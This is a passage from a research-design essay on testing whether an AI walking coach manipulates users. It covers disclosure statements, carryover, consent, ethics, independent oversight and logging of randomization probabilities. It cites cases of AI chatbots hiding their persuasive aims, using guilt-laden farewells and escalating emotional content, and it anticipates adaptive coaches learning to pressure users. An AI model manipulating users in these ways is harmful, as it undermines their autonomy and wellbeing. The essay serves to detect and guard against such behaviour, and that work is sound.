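The app asks about sleep and mood each morning, before that day's randomizations, to test whether pressure works best when people are tired or low. If one morning in five is bad, the standard error for the extra effect of pressure over reasons on those days is about 1.7 points before the corrections above, so the trial could detect only a large difference. Even a large difference would need careful interpretation, because a walk can lift people's mood and they may be grateful that evening for the push.

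### What disclosure does besides informing people

A statement of purpose can change behaviour for reasons other than exposing manipulation. Michaelsen calls this a "double nudge", and cites a study in which the disclosure had a larger effect than the nudge it described. The trial can check for this at decision points where the coach sends no message. If users walk less after those points in weeks with the statement than in weeks without it, the statement itself has discouraged them.

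Irritation may be a smaller problem than it seems. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who learned the chatbot's purpose rated it about five points colder on a 100-point scale and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. But each person had only one conversation, and a weekly statement could become tiresome or go unread. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also expect that its effect may weaken with repetition.

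Their result is also why the trial needs messages that give reasons as a benchmark. The chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence, yet disclosure halved its effect. Part of the drop may come from people learning that the chatbot was hiding its aim. Still, if even factual persuasion can lose half its effect, a 50% drop doesn't by itself show that a coach manipulates. The drop has to be clearly larger for messages that use pressure than for messages that give reasons.

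Research on nudges suggests the opposite, but it is a poor guide to AI coaches. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 results from 23 publications and found that nudges worked, if anything, better when they were explained. 88% of these results were about default options, such as a donation already selected on a form, which have little in common with a coach that writes to someone about once a day for three months. Only two of the studies took place outside the laboratory or the internet, and the advantage disappeared when the analysis was limited to studies with a group that received no nudge.

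If the statement leads irritated users to pause the coach, the messages will also look more effective in those weeks than they are. To avoid this, researchers can keep paused moments in the analysis and count the messages' effect then as zero. In their analysis of M-Bridge, Li and colleagues similarly include moments when people can't receive a prompt in the average.

### Earlier messages and statements carry over

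In trials where people try several treatments in turn, researchers often add a washout period, a break that lets the effect of one treatment fade before the next begins. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (2026) recommends this when the duration of the effect is known. But *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) warns that waiting may not help if the first treatment has changed the person in a lasting way. Learning a coach's purpose probably does this, because users can't simply forget what the coach told them.

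This is a serious weakness of weekly disclosure. Over 13 weekly randomizations, each user has on average 6.5 weeks without the statement, and only about one of them comes before she first sees it. In the other 85%, she already knows the coach's goal.

Suppose a message raises the chance of a walk by eight points for users who have never seen the statement, by four in a week when they see it, and by six in later weeks when they partly remember it. The average effect across all weeks without the statement is 0.15 × 8 + 0.85 × 6 = 6.3 points. The estimated reduction from disclosure would therefore be 2.3 points, although the reduction for a new user is four.

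A better schedule would randomize each user once for the first four weeks, then weekly after that. Half the users would know the purpose from the start, and the other half would not learn it for a month. Comparing these groups uses 11,760 decision points, with a standard error of at least 1.7 points for the effect of messages and 2.4 for the difference between pressure and reasons. The comparison could detect only large changes, but it would address the right question. The later weeks would show whether a reminder matters to people who already know the purpose.

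Earlier pressure may also make later reasons less effective, because the user has stopped trusting the coach. Researchers can check whether reasons work less well when recent messages happened to apply pressure. But they can't use results from a coach that mixes reasons and pressure to infer how a coach that applied only pressure would perform, because each estimate applies only to the message schedule that produced it.

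### Whether the coach shapes its own endorsement

A user might endorse the coach after three months because the coach has taught her to. To test this, all participants, including the group without messages, state which methods they would accept. They do so before the trial, on day 90 and four weeks later. If acceptance of pressure increases more among users of the coach than in the group without messages, the coach has probably changed their standards.

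With 200 people in each group, the test could detect a difference of about 14 percentage points if half of the comparison group accepted pressure, but it could miss a smaller one. The comparison group is still essential because views can change without persuasion. In the five-day study of relationship advice by Akbulut and colleagues, answering the same questions every day may have changed people's views.

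A change of standards isn't always bad. Someone who hated reminders may find after a month that she likes them. Researchers can ask her why, and put more weight on her answer after four weeks without the coach.

### Consent and harms too rare to see

People who agree to a trial of persuasion know that someone may try to persuade them. Velez and colleagues told participants at the outset that they might encounter persuasive information, and acknowledge that this warning may have affected the results. In the walking trial, researchers would have to tell users before they join that some messages may push them and that the coach won't always say why.

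This knowledge is the same at every decision point, so it doesn't bias the comparison between pressure and reasons. It probably makes both effects smaller than they would be among unsuspecting customers, and it may make the statement of purpose less surprising. A trial that finds little manipulation among forewarned users therefore can't rule out manipulation of everyone else.

Volunteers may also differ from customers, because people who hate being pushed are probably the least likely to sign up for a trial that involves it. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million voters and enrolled 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand.

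A trial of this size is likely to miss rare harms. If pressure leads one user in 1,000 to exercise dangerously, a group of 200 has only an 18% chance of including at least one such user. The trial is better at finding rare messages, because it produces about 18,900 of them. A dangerous message that the model writes once in 10,000 times would have an 85% chance of appearing at least once, though somebody would still have to notice it. Velez and colleagues used software that alerted the team to sensitive or unsafe conversations as they happened. A coach would need similar software, along with a way for users to report harm after the trial.

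### Whether it is ethical to randomize pressure

The trial deliberately exposes people to influence that may be wrong. In the DeepMind study of manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues hold that inducing real harm in an experiment is indefensible, so they used low-stakes outcomes. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised their work. De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned adults to guilt-laden farewells from an AI companion, but in one experiment people only read the exchange and imagined it was theirs. Neither study is a precedent for 90 days of pressure in someone's daily life.

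The trial is easier to justify if the coach on sale already applies pressure. Researchers can then recruit existing customers and randomly replace some of that pressure with reasons. This allows the same comparison without putting anyone under more pressure than they would otherwise get. For a new coach, researchers would have to add pressure, which is defensible only if it is mild, users have agreed to it and a committee has approved the range of messages.

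Even mild pressure can hurt some people, so the trial should exclude anyone with a history of compulsive exercise or an eating disorder, and anyone whose doctor has advised against more walking. It also needs a stopping rule, such as ending the pressure for any user who mutes the coach twice in a week or reports distress. Researchers should write this rule down before the trial and compare pressure with reasons only at moments when the rule still allowed both.

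Before their five-day study, Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day pilot with 119 people and saw the model escalate the emotional content of some conversations, so they changed its instructions for every group. After the main study, they explained its purpose to all participants, including those who had left early, and offered to delete their data. The walking trial should also run a pilot to catch unexpected problems, then explain its purpose to everyone who took part, including those who left early, and offer to delete their data.

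Velez and his colleagues' universities classed their study as exempt, a US category for research that carries little risk. An ethics committee should probably scrutinize a trial more closely if it presses people about their health for three months, even though the goal is only to get them to walk. The trial should not expose participants to lies, threats or appeals to grief. Researchers can learn how often a coach produces these by testing it on simulated users, who can't be harmed.

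### Who should run the trial

A company can run this trial most easily, because it controls the software and has the users. But it also has the most to lose from the result, so it could choose a weak form of pressure, write a statement of purpose that nobody understands, or publish only the step counts. A university team can avoid this conflict of interest by building its own coach, as Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot, but it then tests an imitation of the company's product.

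The best arrangement is probably for an outside team to run the trial on the company's real system. The team would write the statement of purpose, control the random choices, register the analysis in advance and have the right to publish whatever it finds. The company would supply the software and the records. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a statement of purpose depends on what the company reports and can mislead. The team should therefore check the statement against the coach's actual instructions and the outcome its algorithm is set to increase.

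Advance registration makes changes to a trial's plan visible, though it doesn't prevent them. Velez and colleagues list six departures from their plan. For example, they dropped a survey planned for four weeks after the trial because the first effect was so small, so readers can see that the trial didn't measure how long the effect lasted. In a trial of manipulation, the follow-up after withdrawal should go ahead whatever the earlier results are, since some people may recognize the pressure only after it has stopped.

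### What adaptive coaches must record

A coach that learns from its users will favour reasons or pressure depending on which has worked on similar people in similar situations, so the two won't be equally likely. Researchers can still analyse its choices, but only if the system saves the probability of each option when it chooses.

Suppose a coach applies pressure with probability 0.8 when a user is low and 0.2 when she isn't, and gives reasons otherwise. Users walk after 20% of messages when they are low and 40% when they aren't, whichever kind they get. In 1,000 messages, half of them sent to users who are low, the plain comparison goes wrong:

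| | Messages to users who are low | Other messages | Walks | Share followed by a walk | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 400 | 100 | 80 + 40 | 24% | 30% |
| Reasons | 100 | 400 | 20 + 160 | 36% | 30% |

Pressure makes no difference to walking, but it seems to reduce it by 12 percentage points because the coach sent most of the pressure to people who were unlikely to walk. To correct this, the analyst divides each walk by the probability that the coach would send the message that preceded it. The result is 300 walks per 1,000 messages for both pressure (80 ÷ 0.8 + 40 ÷ 0.2) and reasons (20 ÷ 0.2 + 160 ÷ 0.8).

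Companies often don't save these probabilities. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) explains that calculating them takes a lot of computation when a system chooses from a large catalogue, and that many systems draw an item at random without calculating its probability. A coach that chooses between silence, reasons and pressure has only three probabilities to store, so the computation required is not a good reason to leave them unsaved.

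The wording is harder, because a language model has no finite list of possible messages. Some providers return the probability of each piece of text the model writes. Many also keep old versions of their models available for a time, so researchers can generate more messages from the same version. Researchers don't need either to compare the two instructions, but both help if they later want to know which phrases mattered.

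| What to save at each decision point | Why researchers need it |
|---|---|
| Whether the user was available, and if not, why | to separate refusals from driving or a flat battery |
| The probability of every option, and the option chosen | to weight the comparison |
| The data the algorithm used and its settings at that moment | to repeat the decision later |
| The system instruction, the model version and the full message | to know what the treatment was |
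| Whether the phone displayed the message and the weekly statement | to find faults in delivery |

Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, recommend testing such records by feeding the saved data back into the algorithm and confirming that it makes the same decision. They ran most of the software for HeartSteps and two other health programs on remote servers, which made it easier to keep complete logs than on a phone or watch with little storage.

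Delivery faults need careful handling because they can be more common under some treatments than others. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* reports that a software problem in the trial with psychotherapy students sometimes hid the review questions, but only in two of the four activities. The researchers treated the affected sessions as unavailable, and also ran an analysis that included them. Including them is safer, because excluding sessions from only some of the activities can undo the balance that randomization created.

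Some algorithms also learn from all users together. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of health messages, describes one that pools all users' ratings of how helpful the messages were. One person's rating then affects which messages others are likely to get, so the users are no longer independent and the usual standard errors may be wrong. To avoid this, the 200 users in the micro-randomized group should keep fixed, equal randomization probabilities throughout, and the learning algorithm should run only in the group that gets the company's own policy.

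The trial tests the coach only as it was during those 90 days, and an algorithm that keeps learning may learn to pressure users later. After release, the company could check for this by replacing a random 5% of the coach's chosen messages with plain reasons and recording the results. With 10,000 users who each get about one message a day, a month of records would estimate the difference between the coach's own messages and plain reasons with a standard error of about 0.4 points, again before any correction for differences between people. If the coach's own messages begin to work better than plain reasons, someone should read them for signs of pressure.
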